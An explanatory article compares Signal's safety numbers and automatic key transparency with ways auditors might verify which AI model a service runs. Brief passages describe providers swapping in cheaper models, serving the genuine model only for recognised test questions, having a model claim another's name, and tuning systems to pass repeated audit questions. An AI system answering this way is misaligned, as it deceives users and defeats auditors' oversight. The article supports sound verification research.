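# Signal's safety numbers as a precedent for checking which AI model a developer is serving

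## What problem do key checks and model checks both try to solve?

Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so the sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipient's devices can unscramble it. Two Signal users can compare a 60-digit *safety number* to confirm that nobody has substituted a false encryption key. Since August 2026, the app has also offered an automatic check that relies on outside auditors. People who use AI models over the internet have a similar problem because they pick a model by name and see only its answers. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out which model is answering, and Signal's checks are a natural precedent to compare them with.

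*Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026), Signal's announcement of the automatic check, gives an example of what could go wrong in messaging. Bob wants to invite Alice for coffee, but his app does not yet have the key it needs to encrypt a message to her. The app requests the key from Signal's server, which keeps a directory of everyone's keys, and encrypts the invitation with whatever key comes back. If an attacker has broken into the directory, that key may be the attacker's.

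In the AI case, an outside auditor (a person or body independent of an AI developer that tests its models or checks its claims) examines a model before release and certifies that it meets a safety standard. Some weeks later, the auditor sends a request to the public service under the same model name and needs to know whether the answer came from the system it examined. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) describe this situation in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They point out that a public model name leads to a configuration that the service puts together for each request, and that operators often change this configuration without changing the name.

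Bob and the auditor both depend on an intermediary to match a name to a key or model they cannot see. Ordinary use won't reveal a wrong match, because the invitation still encrypts under the attacker's key and a cheaper model still writes fluent answers.

### Keys, digests, signatures and trees

When Alice installs Signal, her phone generates pairs of mathematically linked numbers. In each pair, the *private key* stays on the phone, and the *public key* goes to Signal's directory for anyone to use. The most important public key here is her *identity key*, which represents her account long-term. Yen compares a public key to the address of a locked mailbox, where anyone can drop a letter, and a private key to the key that opens the mailbox.

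A small example of the RSA encryption scheme can be worked out with pencil and paper. Let Alice's public key be 55 and her private key 27. To send her the number 7, Bob cubes it to get 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. Alice raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 7. This example is easy to break, because anyone who notices that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out the 27. Real RSA keys, as the Berkeley CS 161 textbook's *Digital Signatures* chapter explains, use two random primes of, say, 1,024 bits (roughly 300 digits) each, and cryptographers believe that nobody can recover such primes from their product in any realistic time. Signal's keys use different mathematics, but cryptographers likewise believe that nobody can realistically work out the private key from the public one.

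A *digest*, or hash, is a short fixed-length value computed from a file or a key. SHA-256, a common algorithm, turns an input of any length into 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), the United States federal standard for such algorithms, any change to a message will very probably change the digest, and finding two messages with the same digest is computationally infeasible. Two people who each hold a one-gigabyte document can therefore check whether their copies match by reading 64 characters to each other.

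The CS 161 textbook's *Cryptographic Hashes* chapter gives a second example that is closer to the present problem. Alice downloads the Ubuntu operating system, computes the digest of her copy and compares it with the one that Ubuntu's developers have printed in the newspaper and on their business cards. An attacker who tampers with the download cannot keep the digest the same. But an attacker who can also tamper with the digest she compares against can change the software, compute the new digest and give her both. The digest lets Alice compare 64 characters instead of a whole file, but she still has to get the correct 64 characters from a source the attacker can't alter.

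*Digital signatures* use a key pair in the reverse direction. Suppose the digest of Alice's message is 13. She raises 13 to the power of 27, her private exponent, and divides by 55. The remainder, 7, is her signature. Anyone who has her public key can cube 7 to get 343, divide by 55, and find the remainder 13, which matches the digest. If someone alters the message so that its digest becomes 14, the signature no longer matches. With keys of realistic size, only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes this check. A valid signature proves that a particular key signed a particular message, but the reader must learn from another source whose key it is.

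A *Merkle tree* extends the digest from one file to a long list, such as a directory of keys. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use, work through a list of seven entries, *d*₀ to *d*₆. Each entry gets a digest, neighbouring digests go together into a new digest, and so on upwards until one value, the root, remains. Write *H* for the hash function and *a* and *b* for the digests of the first two entries. The path from the first entry to the root then runs like this (leaving out a marker byte that keeps entries and inner nodes apart):

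$$a = H(d_0), \quad g = H(a, b), \quad k = H(g, h), \quad \text{root} = H(k, l)$$

Here *h* covers the third and fourth entries and *l* covers the last three. To convince Bob that *d*₀ is on the list, the list's keeper sends him only *b*, *h* and *l*. Bob combines them with the digest of *d*₀ to compute a root, then compares it with the root he already has. For a billion entries he would need about 30 digests. Because a change to any entry changes the root, publishing a root commits the keeper to every entry under it, though the entries may still be false. Laurie and colleagues state that a log does not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, but is meant to let the people named in certificates notice one.

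### Substituted keys and the second channel

The attack on Bob is *key substitution*, in which someone in the middle passes off their own key as the contact's. The attacker, Mallory, makes the directory return her public key when Bob asks for Alice's. Bob encrypts his invitation with that key and sends it. Mallory intercepts it and decrypts it with her private key. She can change the coffee shop before she encrypts the message under Alice's real key and passes it on. Alice's phone decrypts it normally. If Mallory does the same with the replies, both friends see an ordinary conversation, and Mallory reads all of it without breaking the cryptography.

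Yen calls this attack very advanced and unlikely, since it would take either an outsider who gets past the security of major cloud providers or a privileged insider who targets a specific account. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that helps run the automatic check, still treats the lookup as the weak point because every Signal chat begins with a lookup.

The older defence is to compare keys over a channel the attacker does not control. Alice and Bob meet or call each other, and check that the key on his phone is the one her phone generated. The CS 161 textbook's *Certificates* chapter adds that even occasional comparisons are a check on a dishonest key server, because its operator runs some risk of getting caught.

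Keeping the channels separate matters because questions asked within the chat can't reliably expose an impostor. *Key Verification*, a guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains that an impostor who is asked something only the real friend would know can put the same question to the friend at the same moment and relay the reply. Asking an AI model for its name has the same defect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises likely test questions, such as "What model are you?", and has the genuine model answer them while a cheaper one handles everything else. A provider could also simply instruct the cheaper model to give the other model's name.

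### What stands behind a model's name

California's law on frontier AI, as quoted in the National Law Review, defines a model's *weight* as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A tiny model that scores film reviews might have two weights, +2 for each "good" and -3 for each "awful", both set by training. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, has about 405 billion weights.

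Anyone who has a model's weight files can compute a digest and compare it with a published one, as with Ubuntu. But most people never have the files; they send text and a model's name to an API, an interface through which one program calls another, and get text back. That text depends on more than the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis also list the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's words), the retrieval of outside documents, misuse filters, sampling settings, the serving software and the hardware. The *served system* is all of this together, including the numerical precision of the weights and the routing of requests.

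Four parties are involved. The developer trains the model and decides whether to publish its weights. The developer often serves the model too, but a third-party host may serve it instead, either because anyone can download the weights or because the host has an arrangement with the developer, as Microsoft's Azure cloud does for OpenAI's closed models. The user sends requests and usually pays for them. The outside auditor may have special access or may see only what users see. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who keeps secret test material but works only from what the service shows to everyone.

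Whoever runs the machines can serve a different model or variant under the advertised name, which is called *model substitution*. Cai and colleagues explain that this can save the operator money, because a 70-billion-weight model costs less to run than its 405-billion-weight sibling. So does a *quantized* copy, in which the operator has rounded every weight to fewer bits. An operator might also redirect requests without any bad motive, because the right variant is overloaded, but a user who built something on the advertised model is no better off.

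A model's name doesn't fully specify which parts of the served system the provider has promised. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system prompt added by the provider can distort a model's text so much that statistical tests indicate a model swap when none occurred. If the provider promised only certain weights, that result is a false alarm. If a regulator had certified the whole served system, the test has detected a real change but misidentified it as a model swap. Any model check therefore has to start by specifying which parts of the system it covers. A key check doesn't have this problem because a key is a single number that either matches or doesn't.

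### Identity, integrity and safety

People who ask whether they can trust a hosted model tend to treat three separate claims as one. *Model identity* is a claim about which model and configuration produced an answer. *Model integrity* is the claim that nobody has altered that model and configuration since someone recorded or tested them. Safety is a claim about behaviour, for instance that the system refuses to help with a weapon.

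Any of these can hold while another fails. A host may have perfect copies of both the 405-billion-weight model and the 70-billion-weight model on its disks, but send requests for the larger model to the smaller one. The integrity of both files is then intact, but the identity claim is false. A developer may serve the model it names but have rewritten the misuse filter since the audit. The auditor's findings then no longer describe what is running, even if the new filter is better. A system may also be identical to the one the auditor tested and still be dangerous, because the tests were poor or because it failed them.

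Ristea and Mavroudis draw a similar distinction. They argue that anyone who says a system has a certain property is asserting both that some configuration showed the property under evaluation and that people who later use the system under the same name reach that configuration. A flawed evaluation undermines the first assertion, and a silent update undermines the second. After such an update, the evaluation may still be correct about the old configuration, but users can no longer reach it. On their account, relying on a claim requires knowing which system it concerns, but that knowledge is not enough on its own.

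Signal's checks are limited in the same way. Yen writes that the automatic check does not verify who controls a phone number or username, so if Mallory has taken over Alice's whole account, Bob can hold the right key for that account and still be writing to Mallory. Meeting Alice in person would not show Bob whether she keeps secrets, either. The CS 161 textbook makes this point about people who vouch for one another's keys. Bob's signature on Carol's key may attest to who Carol is, but it is not evidence that she is honest or careful. A person who wants to know whether a model is safe still needs someone to test it, and a model check can at most show whether the test results apply to the system they are using.

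### Three questions to put to any check

Checks of this kind work differently, but each can be judged by what it compares, who knows the correct value, and who could cheat.

| Case | What the checker compares | Who knows the correct value | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu download | Digest of the file against the published digest | Ubuntu's developers | Anyone who can alter both the file and the published digest |
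| Signal chat | The keys that two phones hold | Alice and Bob, each for their own key | Whoever controls Signal's directory |
| Open-weight model on a third-party host | The host's answers against answers from a trusted copy | Anyone who has the genuine weights | The host |
| Closed model served by its developer | Today's answers against answers from an earlier test | The developer | The developer |

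The second column already separates keys from models. Bob's phone holds the very key it will use, so he can compare the thing itself. The user of a hosted model holds only answers, and models commonly pick their words partly at random, so that one honest system can give two different answers to the same question. Cai and colleagues accordingly define an honest provider by probabilities. For a prompt *x* and a possible answer *y*, the service must satisfy

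$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt a user might send, where the left side is the chance that the service gives that answer and the right side the chance that the advertised model would. An auditor can only estimate either side from samples. To estimate the right side the auditor needs *reference weights*, a trusted copy of the claimed model, or else a trusted provider that runs one.

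For an open-weight model, a reference copy is available that the suspected host does not control. Signal's users also have an independent reference, because Alice's phone made her key and the directory only passes it along. For a closed model, the developer being audited holds the only authoritative record of what should be running. An auditor who tested the model before release has its old answers, but Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a developer who can guess which questions the auditor will repeat could tune a changed system to answer those questions as before.

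## How does a Signal safety number work, and do people use it?

Bob can check Alice's key by opening their chat, tapping her name and choosing "View Safety Number". His phone shows 60 digits in twelve groups of five and a QR code that holds the same number. Alice does the same on her phone. If the numbers match, each phone holds the other person's real identity key. Trail of Bits writes that users had no other way to detect a false key until the automatic check arrived.

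### From two keys to 60 digits

A safety number has two 30-digit halves, one for each person. Bob's phone computes his half from his own key and Alice's half from the key that Signal's directory supplied for her. Alice's phone does the same. Neither phone gets the finished number from Signal's server, so a dishonest server can affect it only through the information it supplied to each phone about the other person.

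Each half depends on the person's identity key, an identifier for their account, and a version number for the format. Signal's code joins these together and puts them through SHA-512, a hash algorithm that turns any input into 64 bytes. It then attaches the identity key to the result and hashes again, for 5,200 rounds in all. Dowling, in *Secure Messaging Authentication against Active Man in the Middle Attacks*, gives the formula, and *Why iterate 5200 times when computing Safety Numbers in Signal?* (2018), a question-and-answer thread, quotes the source code. With *K* for the identity key, *id* for the identifier, *v* for the version and ‖ for joining end to end, the rounds are:

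$$h_1 = \text{SHA-512}(v \,\|\, K \,\|\, id \,\|\, K), \qquad h_{n+1} = \text{SHA-512}(h_n \,\|\, K)$$

The last result, *h*₅₂₀₀, is 64 bytes long, which is too long to read aloud. Signal's cryptographic library, libsignal, takes the first 30 bytes, splits them into six groups of five, and converts each group into five decimal digits, for 30 digits in total. It does this by treating each group as one whole number and keeping the last five digits, so 724,518,300,427 becomes 00427.

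The phone then joins the two halves with the smaller one first. Without this sorting, Alice's phone would start with her half and Bob's with his, so the two phones would show different safety numbers even when all the keys were right.

In a July 2025 copy, the relevant file in Signal's desktop app (copyright Signal 2020, since revised) sets 5,200 rounds and identifies each person by an ACI, a 16-byte account identifier. An older version from Signal sets the same number of rounds but uses phone numbers. Under the older scheme, Bob's phone couldn't compute Alice's half without her phone number, which it doesn't have if he found her by username.

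The calculation can be done by hand with small numbers. In this example, Alice's identity key is 55 and her identifier is 12. Instead of using SHA-512, each round squares the current value, adds the key, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is the key plus the identifier. After three rounds, instead of 5,200, we keep the last two digits. Alice starts at 67, and her first round gives 67² + 55 = 4,544, which leaves a remainder of 556. The table shows her other rounds, the same steps for Bob, and what happens when Mallory passes off her own key, 87, as Alice's or Bob's.

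| Key and identifier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's key (55), Alice's identifier (12) | 67 | 556 | 121 | 738 | 38 |
| Bob's key (65), Bob's identifier (30) | 95 | 117 | 793 | 804 | 04 |
| Mallory's key (87), Alice's identifier (12) | 99 | 915 | 829 | 395 | 95 |
| Mallory's key (87), Bob's identifier (30) | 117 | 815 | 310 | 475 | 75 |

When both phones have the right keys, they show 0438. If Mallory sits between them, Bob's phone combines his half, 04, with a false half for Alice, 95, and shows 0495. Alice's phone combines her half, 38, with a false half for Bob, 75, and shows 3875. Mallory can't fix the mismatch by changing what the directory returns, because each phone computes its owner's half from a key it generated itself.

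### How hard a match is to forge

Mallory's remaining option is to generate new keys until one happens to give the right half. In the toy version she needs about 100 tries, because a half has only 100 possible values. A real half has 10³⁰ possible values, and every try costs her 5,200 hashes. *Why iterate 5200 times when computing Safety Numbers in Signal?* works out the strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work:

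$$\log_2(10^{30}) \approx 99.7, \qquad \log_2(10^{30} \times 5200) \approx 112.0$$

The second figure matches a comment in Signal's source code, which gives just over 112 bits for 5,200 rounds. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would need about 165 million years to compute 2^112 of them. Sixty digits don't give twice as many bits as thirty, because Mallory can attack the halves separately. She looks for one key that matches Alice's half and another that matches Bob's, which only doubles her work.

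A near match takes much less computation. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) estimates that matching all but one of the six groups in a half takes about 2⁹⁵ hashes. The same imaginary machine could do that in about 1,650 years. If Mallory settles for matching three of the six groups, the machine needs about five seconds, not counting the time to generate the keys.

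The same study tested whether people notice near matches. Its 162 participants each compared 20 pairs of numbers, with a length of 20, 40 or 60 digits. Twelve pairs were identical, four were random, and four differed in only one group of five digits. The researchers put that group just after the midpoint, where earlier work suggested that people pay less attention. Participants rarely rejected identical pairs at any length, but they accepted mismatched pairs significantly more often as the numbers grew longer. The paper concludes that Signal's and WhatsApp's numbers give considerably less security than people usually assume.

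That conclusion needs some qualification, because an attacker would need an enormous amount of computation to produce the false 60-digit pairs used in the test. The study also left out QR codes, which let a phone compare every digit. But it does show that the attention of the person reading the digits is a much weaker safeguard than the hash function.

Some people don't read all the digits. In a mailing-list post, *Question regarding Whatsapp/Signal Safety Numbers*, Joe (2017) describes overhearing a group of friends who were trying Signal for the first time and decided to read out only certain digits. Joe wondered why different people kept saying the same numbers. They did so because a person's 30-digit half is the same in every chat.

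### Why Signal replaced its older fingerprints

Signal used to show two *fingerprints*, or short digests of cryptographic keys, one for the user and one for the contact. Both were in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). *Safety number updates* (moxie0, 2016) explains why Signal stopped using them (moxie0 is the username of Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder). People also associated the word "fingerprint" with police files and unlocking phones, so they thought they should keep their fingerprints secret, though a safety number doesn't need to be secret.

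Signal chose digits because every language it supports has them, whereas many alphabets lack the letters used in hexadecimal. Word lists would have been hard to translate so that speakers of different languages could compare them. Digits are also easy to tell apart by eye and ear, and the new format halved the amount people had to compare.

There is some evidence against Signal's choice of digits. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, cite an experiment by Dechand and colleagues in which people resisted attacks better when the app turned keys into sentences than when it used digits or hexadecimal. Participants found the sentences easy to use but less trustworthy.

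The change to one number per conversation addressed a more basic confusion. When Alice wanted to know whether her chat with Bob was private, the app gave her two fingerprints. It wasn't clear whether she should compare them with each other or compare hers with one on Bob's phone, and if so, which one. The two phones together displayed four strings and two QR codes. With a single safety number, Alice and Bob only have to check whether both screens show the same number.

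It also discouraged people from posting fingerprints on their social media profiles, because a number that belongs to one conversation is less useful there. Many people who had posted fingerprints later reinstalled Signal, which gave them a new key, and forgot to update the post. Friends who compared against the old fingerprint first thought someone was intercepting their messages, then decided the whole check was unreliable. Signal kept the halves of the number separable, so Charlie can still ask Bob whether they both see the same half for Alice.

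Signal had cut the QR code check from two scans to one and put both users' phone numbers in the code. If someone scanned the wrong contact's code, the app could then point out the mistake instead of showing a privacy warning. But some users posted screenshots of their codes on Twitter, unknowingly publishing their phone numbers, so Signal removed the phone numbers from the code in November 2016.

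The phone number stayed in the hash at that time to make forgery harder. If a half depended on the key alone, Mallory could compute a huge table of keys and halves once and search it for any user. With an identifier in the hash, she has to start again for each target. Two days after the post, moxie0 acknowledged that including the phone number could expose some users' numbers. Anyone who had a person's old published key and new safety number could try every possible phone number until the hash matched. A 16-byte account identifier has too many possible values for such a search.

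### What a match proves

If Alice and Bob compare safety numbers outside the Signal chat, a match shows that the two phones they are comparing hold each other's identity keys. If Alice sends her number in the chat, Mallory can replace it with the number that Bob's phone shows.

Signal's help page *What is a safety number?* says that the number "does not verify anyone's identity", but also that a match means users are communicating with the right person. The two statements are compatible if Alice and Bob meet in person. A match shows Bob that his chat is with the phone in front of him, and he recognises Alice, who is holding it. If a fraudster poses as Bob's bank and reads out the number over the phone, it will also match, because nobody has intercepted Bob's chat with the fraudster.

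Only some account takeovers change the safety number. If Mallory gets control of Alice's phone number and registers it on her own phone, that phone generates a new identity key, so the safety number changes and Bob gets an alert. But if Mallory tricks Alice into linking Mallory's computer to Alice's account, Signal gives the computer the account's existing identity key, so the number stays the same while Mallory reads the messages. The number also stays the same if Mallory copies the private key from Alice's phone.

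A compromised phone defeats the check. Malware that reads the screen can capture messages after the app has decrypted them, whatever the safety number is. Dowling adds that an attacker who can draw over the display can show Bob a forged number without any secret keys. Dowling also proposes a modified check that covers the current session as well as the long-term identity keys.

### Why the number changes

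If Alice deletes the app, she also deletes her private identity key. A fresh installation generates a new key, which changes all her safety numbers. Signal notes that a new phone or a reinstallation doesn't always change them. For example, Alice can transfer her account data, including her keys, to the new phone.

When the number does change, Bob sees a notice in the chat, but his phone can't distinguish between Alice buying a new phone and Mallory substituting a key. It receives a new key under Alice's name either way. To find out which happened, Bob has to ask Alice through some other channel. The EFF guide mentions that some people warn their friends before they change phones, so that the notice doesn't startle them.

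Signal originally made users approve every new key before they could send or receive anything more in that chat. Many complained that they wanted to be told about key changes without having to approve them before continuing. moxie0 therefore introduced an *advisory* mode, in which the app records the change in the chat and lets the conversation continue. According to Engadget's *Signal tests changes to how users verify secure contacts* (2017), Signal was testing a refined version by June 2017. The notice stayed on the screen until the user had seen it, and if the key changed just as the user sent a message, the app held the message for approval.

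The same version let users mark a safety number as "verified". Today this puts a checkmark beside the contact's name, on the user's own phone only. The app doesn't check that the user has compared the numbers, although Signal says people should ideally scan the contact's QR code in person first. The mark stays until the user removes it or the number changes. After a change, the user must approve the new number before sending that contact another message. If the contact wasn't marked as verified, Signal tells the user about the change but doesn't require approval.

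### Can people make the comparison?

Researchers first tested this on the old fingerprints. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (Schröder, Huber and colleagues, 2016), 28 computer science students at the University of Vienna chatted on Signal with "Bob", a researcher in another room. Partway through, the researchers intercepted the traffic and substituted a key. The students' messages then failed to arrive, and the students saw an error notice saying that Bob had a new identity. In the instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob and mentioned that they could call him into the room at any time.

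All 28 students noticed the error, but only seven compared the keys correctly. Eight never reached the screen that displayed them. Of the 13 who called Bob in, six still failed to compare the keys, partly because the screen gave no instructions. One student asked, "those are keys, but what am I gonna do with them?" Thirteen of the 28 wrongly believed they had verified Bob. Six of these thought that tapping "Accept" on the new key was the verification, and four had met him or asked him questions.

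Even among the seven participants who compared the keys and found that they differed, only three suspected an attack, while three others thought the app was faulty. These participants had technical training, and the researchers had told them to verify their contact. In a pilot study with six members of the researchers' own groups, who had less guidance, nobody managed to compare the keys.

The move to safety numbers later that year made the task easier. *How Safe Is Safety Number?* (Bicakci, Altuncu and colleagues, 2018) compared the old and new methods with 42 participants. People succeeded more often and finished faster with safety numbers, and both differences were statistically significant.

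Even with a better format, people still have to realize that they should compare something. Vaziripour and colleagues studied this with 36 pairs of friends, who used WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger rather than Signal. WhatsApp's security code has the same 60-digit format as Signal's safety number. One friend had to send the other a credit card number and make sure that nobody else could read it. The twelve pairs who were told only about the general threat found and completed the key check 14% of the time across the three apps. Most of them instead made video calls or asked each other questions that only the real friend could answer.

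The other 24 pairs also saw a few slides, which explained that they needed to confirm they both saw the same "key" but didn't show where to find it. Success rose to 79% overall, with 96% on Viber, 79% on WhatsApp and 63% on Messenger. Viber had users call each other within the app and displayed the key during the call, so they didn't have to work out how to exchange it. On WhatsApp, nearly half the participants scanned the QR code.

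So most people can do the comparison once they know it exists and what it is for. But participants took a long time, averaging 3.2 minutes to find the check and 7.8 minutes to complete it. *Errata Slip* (2017), by Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, withdrew a claim that the apps differed significantly in the time to find it. Many participants complained about the length of the key and took shortcuts.

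### Warnings that are nearly always false alarms

In ordinary use, Signal users see only a notice that a safety number has changed. In *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates*, Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019) tested how people interpret that notice. They had 45 pairs of participants, mostly students, arrange a lunch over Signal and then share holiday photos. Between the two tasks, the researchers simulated a key substitution. They did not ask participants to verify anything during the study.

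Five of the 45 pairs compared their safety numbers. The kind of warning clearly affected whether participants sensed a risk. When Signal failed to deliver their messages, 13 of 30 sensed one, and when it blocked their messages, 16 of 30 did. When the app only placed a notice in the chat and let the messages through, as it does for unverified contacts, 4 of 30 did.

Several people thought the notice was good news. One thought that Signal changed the number now and then so that "it refreshes and makes it harder for people to hack into". Others weren't sure whether the notice was about a phone number, a setting or the connection. Eleven participants flipped the switch that marks a contact as verified, and none of them understood what it did. Seven were just exploring and cleared the warning by doing so.

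Some participants told the researchers that they had grown used to ignoring notices of this kind, with good reason. Suppose Bob has 50 contacts on Signal and each of them reinstalls the app or loses their keys with an old phone every two years. He will see about 25 alerts a year, or 250 in ten years, and most likely all of them will be harmless. If Mallory did attack, the alert would look the same as the others. Wu and colleagues told their participants afterwards that nobody had ever reported such an attack in the wild.

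More forceful alerts get more attention, as the blocked messages in the study did, but they also interrupt all of a person's friends whenever that person gets a new phone. When Schröder and colleagues wrote their paper, WhatsApp had switched off notices about changed keys by default, and they suspected that its developers wanted to avoid confusing and losing users. Signal's rule for verified contacts is a reasonable compromise, but it helps only people who have made a comparison before. It also doesn't help in a new chat, because if Mallory substitutes her key before Bob's first message to Alice, his phone has no earlier key to compare with hers and shows no alert.

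A check on hosted AI models would have the same problem, because most of the silent configuration changes that Ristea and Mavroudis describe are presumably routine. If users received an alert for every change, they would soon learn to dismiss them all, including an alert that the operator had swapped in a cheaper model.

### What helped

In *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (2018), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues added prompts for Signal's safety number check and simplified its steps. They compared the modified app with the original among 30 pairs of participants, who had no training and only a small bonus as an incentive. With the modified app, 90% of participants found and completed the check, compared with 30% with the original, and they did so faster. Many of them were still unsure what the check was for.

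Wu and colleagues aimed instead to help users understand the check, because they thought someone chatting about lunch might reasonably skip it. Their version replaced the message "Your safety number has changed" with a recommendation to do a "privacy check". Before the check, it explained that both people would need to meet or talk on the phone, and it offered "Not now" as a choice. Afterwards, it explained what the result meant.

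Six of the 15 new pairs (40%) completed the check, compared with 11% with the original app. The share of respondents who correctly explained the check's purpose rose from 16% to 50%, and the share who understood what a mismatch meant rose from 28% to 56%. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because both samples were small and young, and the second group saw screens that had no equivalent in the original app.

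The redesign also introduced a new kind of error. In three more pairs, one person tapped the "Match" button by accident or thinking it would start an automatic comparison. The app showed a success message, and that person told their partner that nothing was left to do.

The much higher completion rate in the 2018 study is probably partly due to its bonus and to prompts that pushed everyone towards the check. When Wu and colleagues left the choice open, many people weighed the effort against the risk and declined. One asked, "how necessary is it?" Another suggested switching to "a secure" app like Facebook Messenger, which at the time did not encrypt chats end to end by default.

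Even with clear wording, people still have to arrange the check. Matthias Fassl, a researcher at the German security centre CISPA, spent several months verifying his own contacts and recording how it went. He told Innovations Report, in *On the difficulties of performing authentication ceremonies*, that the hardest part was the planning. He had to go through his contacts to see whom he had not yet verified, meet each of them, and find a way to bring the check into the conversation. Fassl, Gröber and Krombholz write in *Exploring User-Centered Security Design for Usable Authentication Ceremonies* (2022) that people rarely carry out these checks and often don't understand what they are for.

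*Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* (Herzberg, Leibowitz and colleagues, 2021) describes people who skip the comparison as vulnerable to a hacked or malicious server. With Signal's automatic check, they don't have to meet or compare 60 digits, but Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* still directs users to the safety number whenever the automatic check is unavailable.

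## How do outside auditors now check Signal's keys automatically?

Signal launched its automatic check on 11 August 2026, on the same screen as the safety number. Bob taps "Verify automatically", and if the check succeeds, a green checkmark appears with the words "Encryption verified". Alice doesn't have to do anything at that moment.

The automatic checks use a method called *key transparency*. Signal records which public key belongs to which account in a *transparency log*, a record in which later alterations and deletions can be detected. If Mallory breaks into Signal, she can still write a false key into the log, but the system is designed so that this leaves an entry that Alice's phone will find.

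### A ledger that only grows

Yen compares the log to a ledger in a post office. Whenever someone gets a new address, a clerk writes it on a new page at the back, in permanent marker. In Signal, a new page records that someone has registered, changed their phone number or username, or re-created their account. Nobody edits old pages, so if Alice loses her phone and gets a new key, a new entry supersedes the old one.

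The ledger is a Merkle tree, which Signal calls the *log tree*. A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is on a list, as in the earlier example with seven entries. It can also prove that a longer list contains a shorter one unchanged. McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, a draft internet standard, illustrate this with a log that grows from five entries to seven. Say Bob's phone has kept two values from its last visit: *a*, the combined digest of the first four entries, and *e*₅, the digest of the fifth. The server now sends *e*₆ and *e*₇, the digests of the two new entries, and the phone computes the new root itself:

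$$\text{old root} = H(a, e_5), \qquad \text{new root} = H(a, H(H(e_5, e_6), e_7))$$

If someone had altered any of the first five entries in the meantime, the server's new root would not match the phone's result. This check is called a *consistency proof*. The phone repeats it as the log grows, so it never has to download the old entries again.

### Finding Alice among a billion entries

Bob's phone has to find Alice's most recent entry. Reading backwards from the last page could take a billion steps in a log with a billion pages, so the clerk in Yen's analogy publishes a new alphabetical index with every page, listing everyone who has appeared in the ledger so far.

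Signal implements the index as a *prefix tree*, which sorts entries by their bits. A search starts at the top and turns left for a 0 and right for a 1. McMillion and Linker draw a tree with five entries: 00010, 00101, 10001, 10111 and 11011. The search reaches 10111 by going right, left and right. A search for 01100 goes left but then finds no branch to the right, so 01100 isn't in the tree. The prefix tree is also made of digests, so the server can prove to Bob's phone that an entry is present or absent. In McMillion and Linker's design, every change to the prefix tree adds its new root and a timestamp to the log tree, so the log commits Signal to every past version of the index.

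Suppose the ledger has 100 pages and Alice's only entry is on page 37. Bob starts with the index for page 50, which lists Alice, so her entry must be on page 50 or earlier. The index for page 25 doesn't list her. The index for page 37 does, and those for pages 31, 34, 35 and 36 don't. After seven look-ups, Bob knows that her entry is on page 37. Each look-up halves the number of pages left, so for *n* pages he needs about log₂ *n* of them:

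$$\log_2(100) \approx 6.6, \qquad \log_2(1{,}000{,}000{,}000) \approx 29.9$$

Searching a billion pages therefore takes at most 30 look-ups. The real index has to store more than names, because Alice may have changed her key several times, but the principle is the same.

The fixed search route also saves Alice work. Her phone follows the same route Bob's would and checks the pages it passes. It can ignore the rest of the billion, since a false entry can't mislead Bob if no search for Alice reaches it. The companion draft, *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), describes this kind of search as the critical improvement over the older logs for website certificates, where people had to download the whole log to find every entry about themselves.

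Neither phone stores the ledger. Signal's server runs the search and returns the pages and index entries it used, and the phone checks the digests.

### Hiding phone numbers from the people who check the log

A *log auditor* is an independent party that signs the log only if it has stayed consistent. The auditor has to process every change to check this, so a readable log would reveal every Signal user's phone number to it. Ordinary digests would do little to hide the numbers, because an auditor could try every possible phone number, as an attacker could with the early safety numbers.

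Signal instead puts each phone number and username through a *verifiable random function*. This works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute, but anyone with the matching public key can check. When Bob looks up Alice's number, the server computes the scrambled value and proves to his phone that it belongs to that number. The log auditors don't have the private key, so they can't identify entries by hashing every possible phone number. A keyed hash hides the value that each number or username maps to.

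According to McMillion, an auditor in such a system can count the changes and record their order and approximate timing, but can't tell a new account from an updated one. The draft standard also lets an operator add fake entries to hide how fast its service is growing.

Signal also restricts what other users can look up. In Signal-unofficial's *key-transparency-server*, a copy of Signal's server code, a search for a phone number must include the account identifier, the identity key and a separate access key. Bob's app already holds a key for Alice and asks the server to prove that the key in the log matches. Someone with only a list of phone numbers shouldn't be able to use the log as a directory.

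In the same code, a phone number maps to an account identifier, which maps to an identity key. The log has to cover both steps, so that it starts from a name users see. McMillion describes a service that logs keys under internal identifiers but translates usernames into those identifiers outside the log. When someone looks up "Alice", an attacker who controls the translation can return the identifier of the attacker's own account, whose logged key is correct. McMillion considers such a system no more secure than one without key transparency. For the same reason, a log for AI models would have to start from the model's public name.

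### Why the owner has to look

Suppose Mallory controls Signal's server and adds an entry that gives her own key as Alice's. If she adds a proper page and index and all the digests are correct, the log auditors will sign it. The entry has the same form as one added when Alice reinstalls Signal, and the auditors can't read either. Their signatures certify that the log is consistent, but only Alice's side can judge whether an entry is true, because her phone generated the real key.

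Alice's app therefore automatically looks up her phone number and username from time to time and compares the result with the keys on her devices. If Mallory's key is in the result, the app finds it.

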